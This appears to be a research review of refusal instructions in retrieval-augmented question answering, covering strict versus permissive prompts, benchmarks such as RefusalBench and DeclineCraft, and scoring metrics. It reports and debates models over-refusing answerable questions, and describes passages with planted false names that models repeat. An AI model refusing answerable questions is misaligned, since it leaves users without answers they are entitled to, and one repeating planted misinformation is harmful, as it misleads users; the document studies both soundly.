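The experiment's design may have made the strict prompt look worse than it would in an ordinary system. The researchers split each question into smaller ones, and the model answered these separately before combining the answers, so a single refusal could spoil the final answer. One question was which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, a college football game, went on to win the Heisman Trophy. The smaller questions were which Oklahoma player took part in the game and whether Billy Vessels won the trophy. Under the strict prompt the model refused both, but without passages it correctly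 answered "Billy Vessels". An automated check found little support for the answers in the retrieved passages, so the refusals arguably followed the instruction, even though they lost a correct answer.

F1 scoring also gives the permissive prompt an advantage. A refusal scores zero, the same as a completely wrong answer, while a partly wrong answer earns partial credit, so guessing instead of refusing can raise a score but never lower it. Elchafei and colleagues don't separate refusals from errors in these scores, so the scores don't show how many errors the strict prompt prevented. They report that about 30% of questions scored worse under the permissive prompt. For those questions, the strict prompt evidently helped, or at least kept the answers short.

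F1 penalizes extra words. In the Sugar Bowl example, the permissive prompt led the model to name Billy Vessels in two full sentences, which scored 0.16, while the bare name scored 1.00. This problem was more serious in Canedo's experiment, where the strict prompt required a labeled answer followed by a list of evidence and the permissive prompt left the format open. With correct facts in the context, the strict prompt scored 0.579 and the permissive one 0.627, but the strict prompt scored higher when Canedo changed how the scoring program extracted answers from free-form text. Canedo concludes that the experiment cannot measure how much the strict instruction lowers scores when the context is correct.

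Canedo also retracted an earlier finding that facts from the database made answers to complex questions worse. That comparison had used the strict prompt with the facts and a free prompt without them. When Canedo used the strict prompt in both conditions, the facts clearly helped on questions that needed one to three steps, and there was no sign of harm on longer ones. Elchafei and colleagues likewise changed both the passages and the instruction when they compared the strict prompt with answering without passages, so their result does not show that the passages were harmful. Their comparison between strict and permissive prompts is sounder because the passages stay the same.

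### When a passage is false

The answer to "Who sang 'I'm gonna run away from you'?" is Tami Lynn. To create the misleading context, Setiawan took a passage about her and replaced her name with Anne Archer's. The passage still reads naturally and seems to answer the question.

The models were much less cautious about answering when the context contained a planted name or date. They answered 58.2% of the questions with the baseline prompt, 41.6% with the refusal rule and 37.8% when they also had to reason step by step. Under the refusal rule, 63% of the answers repeated the planted name or date, and only 3% were correct.

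This happens because the rule tells the model to refuse when the context is insufficient, not when it is false. Like the guidebook with the misprint, this context is sufficient, so a model that replies "Anne Archer" has followed its instructions exactly. Setiawan still counts every answer in this condition as a failure, including the few correct ones, because the test is whether the model detects that the context is unreliable.

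Some of the fall from 58.2% to 41.6% came from Phi-4-mini refusing more questions overall. On Natural Questions, its answer rate fell by 39 points with misleading passages and by 33 points with supportive ones. Under the rule, Llama still answered 74% of the Natural Questions items with misleading passages, and Qwen answered 71%.

All three models refused misleading contexts more often on HotpotQA. Setiawan suggests that changing a name there often breaks the link between two passages, so the models may have noticed that the passages didn't fit together rather than that a fact was false. Setiawan also checked 200 substitutions by hand and judged 13% to be plainly broken, including one that named a brewery as Indonesia's opponent in a war. Excluding these made little difference to the results.

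Much stronger models are also vulnerable. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *RAG-Stress*, tested 15 systems with two instructions about which source should take priority. The strict one told the model to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, and the permissive one let the model's own knowledge override them. Neither was a refusal rule. The researchers first found the questions that each model answered correctly without documents. They then changed one statement in a document to support a particular wrong answer, and counted how often the model gave that answer. The table shows four of the systems on trivia questions, averaged over three positions of the false statement in the document:

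| Model | Gave the planted answer, permissive | Gave the planted answer, strict | Change in accuracy with unaltered documents, strict minus permissive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 8.3% | 20.3% | −2.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 15.9% | −0.6 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.0% | 38.3% | +1.2 points |
| Search-R1, trained to use search | 41.3% | 49.6% | −1.2 points |

Across all 15 systems, the strict instruction increased the share of planted answers by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 points, depending on the question set. Average accuracy hardly changed with unaltered trivia documents. In a separate test of two small models on 500 questions, the strict instruction increased harmful switches by 14.0 points in one model and 9.7 in the other. It did not clearly increase useful switches, where a true document corrects a mistake in the model's memory.

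Zhou and colleagues used stronger wording than most developers, who don't tell the model to trust documents that seem wrong. However, a ban on outside knowledge implies much the same thing.

### Checking the passages against the model's memory

Setiawan also tried two checks that let the model use its own knowledge again, as a safeguard. Both start with the refusal rule. If the model answers from the passages, it then answers the same question without them.

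The first check compares the model's answer from the passages with its answer from memory. If the model declined to answer from memory or reported low confidence, the system keeps the answer from the passages. If the model gave a confident answer from memory that differs from the one from the passages, the system refuses. The second check differs only in this last case. It uses a separate language model to test whether any retrieved passage contradicts the answer from memory, and refuses if one does.

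| Method | Answered, misleading context | Answered, supportive context | Refused, supportive context, among questions within the model's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages only | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| With refusal rule | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| With comparison of the two answers | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| With test for contradiction | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

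A question counts as within a model's ability if the model answered it correctly from supportive passages under the refusal rule. The second row is therefore zero by definition, and the measure misses the 173 correct answers that the rule removed.

The checks reduced answers from misleading passages by about two thirds compared with the refusal rule alone, but they also made the models refuse many questions they could otherwise have answered correctly. With good passages, comparing the two answers made the models refuse half of these questions, and the contradiction test made them refuse almost a third. With degraded passages, both checks made them refuse more than half.

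The main cause is that these models recall facts poorly but report high confidence in them. When a model's memory contradicts the passage, the memory is often wrong, and the system then discards a correct answer. Setiawan confirmed this for Llama on Natural Questions by using the reference answer in the contradiction test instead of the model's answer from memory. Wrongful refusals with supportive passages dropped from 30.5% to 1.1%, while the model answered about as few misleading questions as before (6.9% compared with 7.4%). No working system could do this, because it would need the right answer in advance. With degraded passages, wrongful refusals remained at 58.3%, possibly because the separate model misclassified irrelevant passages as contradictions.

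The checks also fail when the model gives a wrong answer from memory and a false passage agrees with it, because neither check finds a conflict. If the model declines to answer from memory, there is nothing to compare. When asked without passages, Phi-4-mini declined 95% of the HotpotQA questions, so its results there were almost the same as with the refusal rule alone. An insurer's chatbot would probably have a similar problem, because the model cannot recall policy terms that were not in its training data.

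### How much more faithful the answers became

Developers add strict instructions largely to make answers more faithful, but these experiments provide little evidence about faithfulness. Setiawan graded responses only against reference answers, as did Kachuee and colleagues. Elchafei and colleagues measured how well the passages supported each answer, but published those scores only for the permissive prompt.

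Canedo checked whether the facts that models cited were in the context. With correct facts and the strict prompt, about 91% were, but there is no matching figure for the permissive prompt. In one of Canedo's smaller experiments, putting the evidence first slightly raised this share, by 2.8 points, and slightly lowered the F1 score, by 0.021.

Zhou and colleagues come closest to measuring a gain. The average increase of 10.9 to 13.5 points in switches to a planted answer is an increase in faithfulness, because the models were following the document. It is also an increase in wrong answers, because the researchers counted it only where the document was false. A similar gain could exist where the documents are right and the model's memory is wrong, which is the case developers have in mind. The 500-question test was designed to check for that gain and produced no clear evidence of it.

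### Models that ignore the rule and models that overuse it

Some models don't follow a refusal rule at all. Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, tested 16 models with between 90 million and 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a question and five documents that together contained one answer, no answer or two conflicting answers. The right response was to answer, refuse or report the conflict, respectively. They replaced the real names in the documents with invented ones so the models could not answer from memory.

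They tried four prompts with instructions for all three cases. Most of the models were right about a third of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. Huq and colleagues found that the smaller models and those without training to follow instructions tended to answer every question regardless of the prompt. Larger models with that training could recognize insufficient documents but also tended to refuse when the answer was there. The table shows how often the three most accurate models chose the right type of response, averaged over the four prompts:

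| Model | One answer in the documents | No answer | Conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 41% | 97% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 66% | 94% | 58% |
| Qwen3 4B | 73% | 66% | 76% |

OLMo scored almost perfectly on documents without an answer, but it responded wrongly to more than half of the questions that the documents did answer. In these failures, the model had the right document in its context but did not answer. Outside knowledge was useless in this experiment, so the ban on using it did not cause the failures.

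Model size explains only part of these results. Qwen3 4B was the most balanced of the three models, though it was much smaller than the other two. Qwen3.5 27B was right only 35 to 50% of the time, but the researchers used a version that had not been trained to follow instructions. OLMo 3 7B had that training and still performed at the level of guessing. These scores measure only whether a model chose the right type of response, not whether its answers were correct.

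Huq and colleagues conclude that better prompts alone cannot fix either problem, and report much better results from a classifier based on the model's internal activations. However, they tested only four prompts, which is not many for such a general claim. In the Meta experiment, a change of emphasis nearly doubled the refusals. Wording can therefore change how often a model refuses, but improving its choice of which questions to refuse seems much harder.

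But leaving the rule out is not always safe. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a model trained on prompts, half of which included an instruction to respond "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed the instruction from all the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero, and they recommend always including an explicit instruction. Setiawan's results suggest that not every model depends on one this much, since Llama and Qwen refused nearly all the questions with missing context under the baseline prompt. But that prompt offered "abstain" as one of two permitted decisions, and a chatbot that writes free text has no such field.

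## Which refusals count as mistakes

The third premise in the case for strict instructions is that a model should not answer from its own knowledge when the context doesn't support an answer. Experiments alone cannot settle this, because whether a refusal is a mistake depends on which questions the model should have answered. Researchers use at least three standards for over-refusal, and the same refusal can be correct by one and a mistake by another.

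### Three standards for the same refusal

Suppose someone asks when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended. The search returns ten passages about the Games, including one on the debut of the monobob, a bobsleigh event for one person, but none gives the closing date. The model replies "I don't know", although without any passages it would have correctly answered 20 February. (The example is adapted from Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, who are a different team from the one behind RAG-Stress.)

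- *The context standard*: the model should answer if the context supports an answer. None of the ten passages does, so the refusal is correct.
- *The ability standard*: the model should answer if it gets the question right when given a good passage. It could easily copy the date from a passage about the closing ceremony, so the refusal is a mistake.
- *The own-knowledge standard*: the model should answer if it gets the question right without any context. It does, so the refusal is again a mistake.

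Under any of these standards, the over-refusal rate is the share of questions the model refuses among those it should answer. The standards differ only in which questions those are, but the choice can change the rate greatly. In the *In RAG We Trust?* experiment with irrelevant passages, the model refused in all 147 runs. By the context standard, none of those refusals was a mistake. By the own-knowledge standard, 123 were, because the model gave that many correct answers without passages. By the ability standard, about 114 were if the ordinary search results count as good passages, and probably more if every passage had really been good.

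The standards also differ on other cases. The table adds a question about who won the 2022 Citrus Bowl, a college football game. The model cannot answer this question unaided. In the first three rows, the model could find the answer in a good passage.

| The model refuses when... | Context standard | Ability standard | Own-knowledge standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No passage gives the closing date, but the model knows it | Correct | Mistake | Mistake |
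| No passage names the Citrus Bowl winner, and the model doesn't know it | Correct | Mistake | Correct |
| One of ten passages names the winner, and the model doesn't know it | Mistake | Mistake | Correct |
| The passages give the figures for a calculation that the model always gets wrong | Mistake | Correct | Correct |

Each standard gives a result that is hard to defend. Under the context standard, the refusal in the last row is a mistake, even though the model's answer would have been wrong. Under the ability standard, the refusal in the second row is a mistake, even though the cause was a failed search. Setiawan avoided this problem by counting wrongful refusals only where the context contained the answer. Under the own-knowledge standard, the refusal in the third row is not a mistake, even though the model ignored a passage that answers the question.

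Another weakness of the ability standard is that it can miss refusals by a model that has a good passage. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) found that, when the model had a passage containing the answer, refusals made up 20% of failures for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 24% for one with 7 billion. The context standard counts all of these refusals as mistakes, but the ability standard counts none of them if the same run is also used to test ability, because the model did not answer those questions correctly.

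### What irrelevant passages do to a model's knowledge

Zhou and colleagues sort questions into four groups by whether the model can answer correctly without the context and whether the context contains the answer. The model should refuse only in the group where neither is true.

To find out what a model knew, the researchers asked it each question repeatedly without context and sorted the questions into "highly known", "maybe known", "weakly known" and "unknown". They decided the model should answer questions in the first two groups. By this standard, a model can "know" an answer it sometimes gets wrong, and a different cut-off would change the over-refusal rate.

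They then added passages. The irrelevant ones resembled the question in wording and meaning, as the near misses of a real search do. The table shows what Qwen-2.5-7B did with the questions it knew, from a set of simple factual questions in Chinese:

| Context | Refused | Answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 21.7% |
| Ten irrelevant passages | 35.5% | 50.0% |
| One good passage and nine irrelevant ones | 0% | 1.3% |

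The model refused more than a third of the questions it could answer on its own when given ten irrelevant passages. With a single good passage, it refused no questions, whether or not it could answer them on its own, so the count of mistaken refusals is zero under any definition.

The wrong answers matter more than the refusals here. Given only irrelevant passages, the model correctly answered fewer than one in five of the questions it could answer without passages, and most of its attempts were wrong. It would probably have got most of the refused questions wrong too if it had attempted them. The claim that it would have answered them correctly holds only if the system also removes the passages. Allowing the model to use its own knowledge might not be enough, because the irrelevant text seems to interfere with that knowledge.

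Whether the model refused also had little to do with whether it knew the answer. It refused 35.5% of the known questions and about 37% of the others (calculated from the published percentages). Zhou and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B, tested in English, refused more of its "highly known" questions when all the passages were irrelevant. Both models are small by current standards, and each question needed only one fact.

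### The dispute over answering from memory

The argument for requiring a refusal is that users need to be able to check what they are told. If an insurer's chatbot sometimes answers from memory, customers can't tell which statements are supported by a policy document, so even the supported ones become less useful. On this view, the model was right to refuse the Olympics question even though it could have given the correct date from memory.

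Muhamed and colleagues adopt this position in RefusalBench, as do Song and colleagues in their 2025 measure, Trust-Score. *DeclineCraft* lists both works among the benchmarks in which models are told to answer only from the supplied documents.

The argument for counting such refusals as mistakes is that the user asked a question the system could answer, and it refused only because its search failed, which the user has no way of knowing. Zhou and colleagues accordingly call it incorrect to refuse a question whose answer the model knows. Joren and colleagues and Kachuee and colleagues don't make this argument, but they grade against a reference answer, so a correct answer from memory earns full credit.

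Neither kind of experiment can refute the other position. The third premise in effect adopts the context standard whenever the context is insufficient, so a high over-refusal rate by the own-knowledge standard isn't evidence against the premise. Likewise, RefusalBench marks an answer from memory as a failure, but doing so presupposes the premise and so isn't evidence for it.

How much the choice matters depends partly on how often answers from memory are right, which can be measured. The less reliable those answers are, the more refusals protect customers. Even GPT-4o, the best of the models that Joren and colleagues tested on MuSiQue, was right on only about 61% of the questions with insufficient context. A customer who receives such answers mixed in with supported ones, and can't tell which are which, has reason to complain. But someone who wants a likely answer and can easily check it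 may well prefer an unsupported answer to a refusal.

### A test that judges refusals by the context

To build RefusalBench, Muhamed and colleagues began with 100 items from Natural Questions that all the leading models in the study answered correctly from the original Wikipedia passage. They then had language models damage the question or the passage in 176 ways, which fall into six kinds. One original question asks when the East India Company took control of India, and the passage states that it gained a foothold there in 1611. The damaged version asks only about "the company" and adds a sentence about the Dutch East India Company, so the model should refuse because the question is ambiguous. (A foothold isn't control, so a careful reader might refuse the original too.)

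The damage comes in three intensities. At low intensity, a competent model should answer despite the damage. At medium and high intensity, it should refuse and give the right reason. Four models wrote the damaged versions, and a version entered the test only if all four approved it. This produced 1,600 test items with one document each. Another 1,506 items came from questions with several documents. An expert reviewed 180 items from each set and accepted 93.1% of the single-document items and 88.3% of the others, so a noticeable minority of the labels may be wrong.

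Muhamed and colleagues tested more than 30 models. With one document, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but it also refused over 60% of the answerable questions. Its low rate of missed refusals therefore reflects a tendency to refuse more than an ability to tell which questions are answerable. Among the other models too, those that missed fewer refusals generally refused more answerable questions.

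GPT-4o's 60% refusal rate on this test's answerable questions would not carry over to ordinary questions. The answerable questions are the ones with low-intensity damage, and GPT-4o had answered all of them correctly before they were damaged. Some models refused financial questions because "bank" has two meanings, which is plainly a mistake because the context made the meaning clear. Others refused because of small numerical discrepancies, but an auditor might want a model to refuse in that case.

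Some of the missed refusals may also have been correct answers. If someone deleted the year from the East India Company passage and a model still answered "1611", its answer would match the original reference answer but fail the test, because the test expects a refusal. Joren and colleagues would give the same answer full credit.

### Knowing when to refuse and knowing why

The main score in RefusalBench is refusal accuracy, which requires the model to refuse for the right reason. Claude 4 Sonnet had the best score with one document, 73.0%, but scored only 36.1% with several documents. DeepSeek-R1 had the best score with several, 47.4%.

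A model can fail by answering or by refusing for the wrong reason. The table separates these for questions with one document, averaged over the models:

| Kind of damage | Example | Answered | Refused, right reason | Refused, wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "The company" could be British or Dutch | 50.1% | 31.4% | 18.4% |
| Contradiction | Revenue is both $10 million and $12 million | 12.3% | 82.7% | 5.0% |
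| Missing information | The chief executive's name is absent | 11.5% | 88.1% | 0.4% |
| False premise | The question concerns a "Mars division" that doesn't exist | 4.3% | 53.2% | 42.4% |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, and the context has two salaries | 5.7% | 7.6% | 86.8% |
| Opinion or prediction | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, and the context has their sizes | 9.5% | 49.5% | 41.0% |

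When a question asked for a different level of detail than the context provided, the models almost always refused to answer, but they rarely gave the reason the test required. In 82% of cases they said that information was missing. That is a reasonable explanation, since a context that gives two salaries, for example, does lack the average income of a city. Refusal accuracy still counts these refusals as failures, even though the model was right not to answer. Ambiguous questions are a more serious problem, because the models answered half of them.

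The reason for a refusal affects what the system can do next. If information is missing, it can search again. If the question is ambiguous, it can ask which company the person means. If two documents disagree, it can pass both to a member of staff. But the case for strict instructions depends mainly on whether models refuse when they should, and refusal accuracy understates how well they do this, at least with one document.

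Deciding when to refuse also becomes a problem when the prompt contains several documents. The models answered 56.9% of the questions with missing information, compared with 11.5% when there was one document. They also refused more of the answerable questions (45.9% compared with 34.3%), so they had not simply become less cautious. Muhamed and colleagues found cases where an irrelevant passage distracted the model from the useful one, such as a passage about a "charging foul" in sport when the useful passage was about credit charges. Most real systems put several passages in the prompt, so the results with several documents are probably the better guide.

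### When neither source has the answer

Some researchers count a refusal as correct only if both the context and the model's own knowledge are insufficient. This standard follows Zhou and colleagues' grid and avoids the odd verdict in the third row of the first table. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* (2026) and *DeclineCraft* both state it explicitly.

This standard is hard to test because the experimenter has to show that the model doesn't know the answer. *DeclineCraft* uses the video game Minecraft, which regularly gains new items, and bases its 300 unanswerable questions on wiki pages created after 31 March 2025. As a check, the models also answered these questions without retrieval. The best model was right about 20% of the time, probably by guessing from similar items.

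One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the retrieved pages cover only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context didn't contain the answer. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor "is not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points. *DeclineCraft* calls this a premise denial and counts it as a failure, because a model with old information has no basis for claiming that something doesn't exist now. With retrieval, premise denials made up 13.8% of the responses to unanswerable questions. Counting them as refusals would make some models, especially in the Qwen3.5 family, look much more cautious than they are.

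The test covers 27 models, several of them from 2026. The table shows how often some of them declined after one search, with permission to use their own knowledge:

| Model | Declined, unanswerable questions | Declined, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning | 87.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B without reasoning | 83.3% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 70.3% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.5 27B without reasoning | 36.0% | 1.0% |
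| Qwen3.5 27B with reasoning | 15.6% | 0.1% |

Over-refusal was rare in this test. Of the 40 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, 37 attempted at least 95% of the answerable questions. Missed refusals were much more common, and newer models were not clearly better at avoiding them. But with the RefusalBench prompt, which forbids outside knowledge, the same models declined many of the answerable questions. So whether a model looks overcautious or overconfident depends partly on the prompt.

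Models that are allowed to use their own knowledge can also become too confident in it. *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph* tested GPT-4o mini with documents that were irrelevant to the question. The model refused only 12.66% of the time with the default prompt of GraphRAG, a system that organizes documents into a network of linked facts. A version that relied only on external knowledge refused more often. A developer who accepts answers from memory might still choose a strict prompt, because the model's confidence in what it remembers is unreliable.

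### Business questions that call for a refusal

Businesses have some of the strongest reasons to adopt the context standard. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds a test from 491 queries in the logs of working systems, covering fields such as medicine, law, finance and energy. A typical instruction asks for tables of revenue by region, with the words "Data Unavailable" instead of an estimate where data is missing. In 227 of the test cases, the passages are on topic but don't contain enough information to answer.

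Claude Opus 4.5 correctly refused 42.7% of these cases, the best result among 13 models. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and no reasoning had the lowest rate, 6.6%. All 13 models date from 2025. *DeclineCraft* includes newer models, but neither test includes the strongest commercial models of 2026.

These results look very different from Setiawan's, where much smaller models refused nearly every question with missing context. The type of question may explain much of the difference. Setiawan asked for single facts, such as a singer's name. A request for a summary or a report leaves the model plenty to write about even when a crucial figure is missing.

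Miao and colleagues count every answer to an unanswerable case as a hallucination, which gives the lowest-scoring model a rate of 93.4%. Their scoring doesn't use reference answers, so we can't tell from it how many of those answers were false. Some may have been correct answers from the model's own knowledge, though a business that needs a document to support each statement would still reject them.

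Miao and colleagues compared test cases that included explicit rules about missing or conflicting information with cases that did not. With the rules, all 13 models were better at pointing out contradictions between documents, but only two showed a statistically significant improvement in refusing unanswerable questions. Claude Opus 4.5 was slightly worse at refusing them, though the difference could be due to chance. The two groups contained different questions, and only 69 of the unanswerable cases lacked the rules, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

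Reasoning has inconsistent effects on refusal, so a developer would have to test the particular model. In EnterpriseRAG, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B refused 18.1 percentage points more of the unanswerable cases than the standard version. In RefusalBench, extra reasoning raised Claude 4 Sonnet's refusal accuracy by less than one point. In *DeclineCraft*, reasoning raised the rate of correct refusals from 35.0% to 63.4% for Qwen3 8B but lowered it for Qwen3.5 27B.

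### Choosing a standard for a system

The third premise is reasonable only for some systems, such as those used by an insurer, a law firm or a hospital with its own treatment protocols. If a nurse asks for the maximum dose of a common drug and the search misses the protocol, the model may well be able to give the textbook dose from its training data. But the hospital may have set a lower maximum, so the model should refuse.

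The combined standard suits a travel company's chatbot or a general research assistant. The documents are there to improve the answers, and refusing to give the date of a closing ceremony protects nobody, since the user can check it in seconds.

The two positions rarely conflict over a company's own files, because the model can seldom answer questions about those files without retrieving them. They conflict most when people ask general questions of a system meant for specific documents, as with the nurse's question about a common drug.

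The ability and own-knowledge standards are more useful for diagnosis than as rules for a working system. A developer can use the ability standard to check whether a new prompt makes the model refuse questions it previously answered from the same good passages. The own-knowledge standard shows whether the retrieved passages keep the model from giving answers it would give without them.

A system can also separate the two sources in its reply: "The documents do not give the date. From general knowledge, the Games ended on 20 February 2022." The user gets the answer and knows that no document supports it. The second sentence would still lower a faithfulness score. The hospital might also not want a similar reply about the drug, because a nurse in a hurry could remember the dose and forget the warning.

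## Measuring refusals and answer quality together

Even after a developer has decided which questions a system should answer, the system can improve many of the usual figures just by refusing more. If it answers only the question it is surest of, it may well score 100% on the questions it answers, and if it refuses everything, it makes no errors. The share of all questions answered correctly is biased the other way, towards answering, because a refusal can never raise it. So if a developer compares prompts on only one figure, the choice of figure largely determines which prompt scores best.

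### An invented example

In this invented example, a company tests two prompts on the same 1,000 questions. The retrieved passages give sufficient context for 700 of them but not for the other 300.

| Prompt | Outcome | Sufficient context (700) | Insufficient context (300) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Correct | 560 | 90 | 650 |
| | Wrong | 105 | 150 | 255 |
| | Refused | 35 | 60 | 95 |
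| Strict | Correct | 504 | 15 | 519 |
| | Wrong | 56 | 35 | 91 |
| | Refused | 140 | 250 | 390 |

Let C, W and R stand for the numbers of correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, with a subscript 1 for questions with sufficient context and 2 for the others. N is the total number of questions. The usual rates are then:

| Rate | Formula | Permissive | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | (R₁ + R₂) / N | 9.5% | 39.0% |
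| Coverage | 1 − refusal rate | 90.5% | 61.0% |
| Selective accuracy | (C₁ + C₂) / (N − R₁ − R₂) | 71.8% | 85.1% |
| Over-refusal rate | R₁ / (C₁ + W₁ + R₁) | 5.0% | 20.0% |
| Missed-refusal rate | (C₂ + W₂) / (C₂ + W₂ + R₂) | 80.0% | 16.7% |
| Precision of refusals | R₂ / (R₁ + R₂) | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| Recall of refusals | R₂ / (C₂ + W₂ + R₂) | 20.0% | 83.3% |

The last four rows use the context standard.

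The company could truthfully report either that the strict prompt raised accuracy from 71.8% to 85.1% or that it reduced the number of correct answers from 650 to 519. The strict prompt avoids 164 errors but loses 131 correct answers. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm an error does, which none of these rates measures.

Whether the extra refusals are a good trade depends on the context, which the totals alone don't show. On net, the 190 extra refusals with insufficient context replaced 115 wrong answers and 75 correct ones. The 105 extra refusals with sufficient context replaced 49 wrong answers and 56 correct ones. The second premise, that most of the lost answers would have been wrong, therefore holds when the search failed to find sufficient context and narrowly fails when it succeeded.

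Refusal precision barely differs between the prompts, although they behave very differently. It also depends heavily on the test set. If the search succeeded for 900 of the 1,000 questions and the model behaved the same way within each group, the strict prompt's refusal precision would fall from 64.1% to 31.6% because there would be fewer questions to refuse correctly. The over-refusal and missed-refusal rates would not change. The trade-off would also get worse, with 97 correct answers lost for 101 errors avoided. A company should therefore weight its results by how often its own searches fail, since published test sets can contain far more unanswerable questions than an ordinary service receives.

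### How faithfulness scores treat refusals

*Faithfulness*, a page in the documentation for the scoring tool Ragas, defines the score as the number of supported claims divided by the total number of claims. "I don't know" contains no claims, so its score is zero divided by zero. Someone has to decide whether to count the refusal as perfect, because nothing in it is unsupported, count it as zero, or leave it out of the average.

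The choice can reverse a comparison. Suppose that, in the invented example, the answers given under the permissive prompt have an average faithfulness of 0.80 and those given under the strict prompt 0.90. The average over all responses is then:

| How refusals count | Permissive | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| As perfect | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Not at all | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| As zero | 0.72 | 0.55 |

Some refusals also contain statements that look like claims. "The passages do not name the capital of Victoria" is a statement about the passages, and a judge model (a language model that grades responses) could plausibly mark it as supported or unsupported. *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from the software company Langfuse, advises telling the judge that statements of inability are not claims and should not lower the score. That is sensible, but it brings back the problem of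 scoring a response without claims.

Tools also differ in how they define a faithful claim. DeepEval, another common tool, accepts a claim if it does not contradict the context, according to its maker, Confident AI. This is much more lenient than requiring the context to support the claim. If the passages never mention the capital of Victoria, the answers "Melbourne" and "Sydney" would both score zero by Ragas's definition and full marks by DeepEval's, though Confident AI offers an optional setting that penalizes ambiguous claims.

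The lenient definition produced an odd result in a study from May 2026. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared five search methods on 250 biomedical questions. GPT-4o mini wrote the answers and also graded them, using DeepEval. For comparison, the model answered the same questions without any passages:

| Condition | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy |
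|---|---|---|
| Five search methods (range) | 0.893–0.902 | 0.658–0.701 |
| No passages | 0.978 | 0.287 |

Answers generated without documents scored higher for faithfulness than those from any search method. Bal and Puhan attribute this to the definition of faithfulness, since an answer cannot contradict a context that doesn't exist. They advise reading faithfulness together with relevancy, which measures how directly a response addresses the question.

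Refusals may also have contributed. Bal and Puhan prompted the model to respond "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" if the documents didn't contain enough information, which is always the case when there are no documents. They describe the answers without passages as generic, not as refusals, but they didn't count refusals, and many refusals would also produce high faithfulness and low relevancy. Relevancy is only a partial remedy because a correct refusal probably scores poorly on it as well.

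Bal and Puhan also take the uniformly high faithfulness across search methods as a sign that their strict prompt suppresses invented claims. It may, but they used that prompt throughout, so they have no results from another prompt to compare.

### Trust-Score

*Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* (Song, Sim and colleagues, 2024) proposed Trust-Score, a composite score that explicitly includes refusals. It is the unweighted average of three parts. Each part uses F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which here do not measure word overlap.

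- *Refusals*: the F1 for refusing unanswerable questions, averaged with the F1 for answering answerable ones. A question counts as answerable if the passages support at least one fact in the reference answer.
- *Answers*: the share of the reference facts found in the passages that the response also contains. The precision averages this share over the questions the model answered, and the recall averages it over the questions it could have answered from the passages.
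- *Citations*: whether the cited passages support the statements, and whether each citation is needed. Only answered questions count.

The score for answers gives partial credit, but only for facts that are in the passages. Suppose a reference answer has three facts, two of them in the passages, and the model gives one of those two and supplies the third fact from its training. It scores one half, while an ordinary measure of recall would give it two thirds. Song and colleagues deliberately give no credit for the third fact, because otherwise a model could raise its score by ignoring the documents. They acknowledge that in many applications the model should use its own knowledge, and Trust-Score is not meant for those.

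In the invented example, if each question has a single reference fact, the strict prompt raises the refusal part from 56.6 to 79.0. It also raises the answer part from 69.8 to 76.9, even though the model gives fewer correct answers. Of the 131 correct answers lost, 75 were to questions with insufficient context and earned no credit in the first place. Losing the other 56 lowers recall from 80.0% to 72.0%, but precision rises from 61.9% to 82.6% because the model gives far fewer answers in total.

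The average can also make an almost useless system look acceptable. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, Llama 3 8B answered only 14 of the 948 questions (1.5%) when its prompt included two worked examples. Those answers had good citations, so it scored 86.5 for citations and 39.4 overall. When the model instead wrote answers without the documents and attached citations afterwards, it answered 77.5% of the questions. Its overall score was 38.1, slightly lower than when it refused nearly everything, though few people would prefer the system that refused so often.

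A model that refuses every question still gets a Trust-Score above zero. Llama 2 7B did so on ASQA and received 8.8, all of it from the refusal part, because Song and colleagues give a model that answers nothing zero for citations. On ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations, Llama 3 8B refused everything and received 14.7, because 79% of those questions were unanswerable from the passages. Trust-Score is therefore hard to interpret without its three parts and the share of questions answered.

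### The coverage-accuracy curve

Testing two prompts gives two combinations of coverage and selective accuracy. A developer cannot tell from these whether another way of choosing which 39% of the questions to refuse would give higher selective accuracy than the strict prompt.

If the system attaches a confidence score to each answer, the developer can trace the whole trade-off. The answers go in order from most to least confident. The developer then calculates selective accuracy for the most confident answer alone, for the top two, for the top three, and so on until the system answers everything. Plotted against coverage, these values form the coverage-accuracy curve. The area under it is their average:

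area = (1/n) × Σ (correct answers among the k most confident) / k, for k = 1 to n

If five answers, ranked from most to least confident, are correct, correct, wrong, correct and wrong, selective accuracy is 100%, 100%, 67%, 75% and 60% as coverage grows. The area is the average of these values, 0.80. The same answers would give 0.87 in the best order and 0.29 in the worst. A confidence score unrelated to correctness would give 0.60 on average, the overall accuracy.

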